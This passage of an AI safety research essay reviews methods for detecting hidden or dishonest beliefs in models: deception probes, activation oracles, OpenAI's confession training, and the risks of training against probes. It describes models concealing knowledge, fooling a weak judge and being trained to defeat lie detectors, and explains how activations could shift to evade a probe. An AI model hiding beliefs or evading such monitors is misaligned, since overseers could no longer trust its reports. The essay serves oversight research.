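Different lies may also require different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception, but only eight of them ranked among the top three at detecting the type they were made for. Several types were easy for many of the probes to detect, which suggests that the probes partly detect a general intent to deceive. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes worked better on new datasets when they used only the activation patterns linked to the roles a model can play. If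 deception probes work by recognising a deceptive character, they may have little to detect in a predictor, because it isn't playing a character.

Most of these tests still rely on dishonesty that researchers planted. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), from November, trained probes on model replies. It counted a reply as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and got wrong a statement it otherwise answers correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) offers a more natural test because its models conceal knowledge due to censorship that the researchers did not add. One of these models gave so few truthful answers that the researchers had to generate 300 more before they could choose a method for detecting its lies.

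### Asking another model to read the activations

Researchers use a probe to answer a single question they chose in advance. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal called thought logging, which is to build a system that keeps a running list of as many of an AI's beliefs and other attitudes as possible.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They used about a million training examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and tasks that involved predicting the text before or after the activations.

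In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, it identified a secret instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle got about 14% of the facts right for the openly available models and 35% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. An oracle can therefore retrieve some knowledge that isn't in the prompt, but it is wrong too often for anyone to rely on a single answer. Karvonen and colleagues add that it frequently guesses when it has little information, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

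*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for details. Many apparent successes could also be explained more simply by text inversion, where an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that. At the plant, an oracle that reconstructed the question about the compound could give its own answer about the chemistry, and the operators would mistake this for the predictor's belief.

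*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reduced some of these faults by using better training questions and activations from several layers. It also found that the oracles performed poorly partly because they tended to answer "No". On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time, but 83% of the time it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a random case of flattery than for a random case without it.

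Repeating the question is another way to filter out guesses. On the secret-word test, an oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Agreement wouldn't help against text inversion, since an oracle can repeat its own opinion ten times. Bauer and colleagues still found frequent hallucinations, and extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat a simple linear probe. For a single well-defined question, such as whether a release will injure people, a probe is probably the better tool.

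### Training a model to confess

Researchers can also train the model to disclose its own faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model is told to state what requirements the answer should have met, whether it met them, and where the model was unsure. A separate reward model grades this confession only for honesty, and admitting misconduct never lowers the reward for the original answer.

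In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model incorrectly labels its sentences with these counts, then writes in its confession that it didn't meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so we can't tell from it what fraction of violations went unconfessed. If the model broke its instructions in 22% of cases, it would have failed to confess one violation in five. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

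One experiment used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. The model's answers became less accurate as it learned to fool the judge, but its confessions became more accurate. This is some evidence against the fear that a model will exploit any grader it can. OpenAI thinks this happened because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge.

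That explanation resembles the hope that an honest reporter is simpler than a human simulator, and it has the same main weakness. The judge could check the letter by counting its words, but a judge who had never heard of the damp-air reaction wouldn't notice if a predictor left it out of its estimate. A confession that matched the judge's beliefs would then get full marks. A predictor also has less to confess than a chatbot, because its only instruction is to give the right probability.

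### When a probe becomes part of training

Suppose a probe reads a belief of 0.97 but the network reports 0.5. Developers could train the network until the two agree, which is one form of the feedback that Friedl and colleagues suggest. This training can raise the report to 0.97, which is what the developers want. But it can also change the activations until the probe reads 0.5, while the network keeps the knowledge in a form that the probe doesn't detect.

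The second outcome could happen in practice. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model withholds, along with a model that the researchers trained to defeat it. They recommend using the method as one signal among several. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, so even the low scores they report may overstate how well the detectors would work on a network trained that way.

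Developers could reduce the risk by freezing every layer up to the one that the probe reads and training only the later ones. The activations would then stay fixed, so training could make the report match the probe only by changing the report. But the report would also repeat the probe's mistakes, including any confusion between harm and expert opinion.

A safer use is to keep the probe out of training and reject networks that fail it. Suppose half of all newly trained predictors hide something, and the probe catches 90% of those and passes every honest one. About 9% of the predictors that pass would then be hiding something. If 99% of new predictors hid something, about 91% of those that passed would too. Rejection works well when dishonest networks are already uncommon, and it becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting the training method until a network passes.

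### Is a predictor easier to check?

A system that states probabilities is in some ways easier to check than a chatbot. Detecting a chatbot's lies means deciding whether a sentence is a lie, which depends on what the model believes and, on some definitions, what it intends. With a predictor, developers can compare the reported probability with the probe's reading, since both are on the same scale. A report of 0.5 and a reading of 0.97 differ by about 3.5 in log-odds, and that gap is worth investigating whatever its cause.

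The gap wouldn't prove that the predictor had withheld a belief. A probe learns from labels, so it can combine pieces of information that the network never put together. For example, the activations might represent the compound's structure and tonight's humidity, while only the probe has learned that the combination is dangerous.

Interventions can help to settle this, and they should be more precise in a predictor because it has one known job. Herrmann and Levinstein note that use is hard to test in a language model because nobody knows what the model is trying to do with its beliefs. In an earlier example, the predictor gave injury a probability of 0.95 if the compound turned into an irritant gas in damp air, 0.45 if it didn't, and 0.875 overall. Developers could find the activations that represent the reaction and push them to "true" and then to "false". If the report moved to about 0.95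 and then 0.45, the predictor would be using that belief as its own probabilities require. If the report hardly moved, either the developers had found the wrong activations or the Explainer's reason wasn't what produced the estimate.

LawZero's separate forms for facts and claims would allow another check. Developers could train one probe on "this compound is harmful" and another on "toxicologists call this compound harmful". If the two probes had nearly the same weights, the factual form might have come to express expert opinion instead of fact. To confirm this, developers would need cases where the experts were wrong, such as harmful substances that toxicologists once considered harmless. The predictor would have to answer from records made before the mistake was discovered, because later records would include the experts' corrected view.

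A predictor is also harder to check because its answer is a bare number, with no written reasoning for a judge to read. The detector that did best on the models trained to lie relied on that reasoning. Probes, too, are least reliable at the small probabilities that the guardrail compares. A probe trained on statements known to be true or false learns to separate the two, but that training doesn't teach it to tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. Calibrating its readings at that level would take tens of thousands of relevant cases, as it does for the predictor's own reports.

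No published experiment has applied any of these methods to a predictor trained on contextualized data. A useful first experiment would copy the design of the Bob experiment. Researchers could train a small predictor from scratch on records in which every expert overlooks one hazard that measurements elsewhere in the data reveal. They could test whether a probe trained on other hazards finds this one when the predictor's report leaves it out. They would know the right answer because they had built the data, and they would not have taught the predictor to lie.
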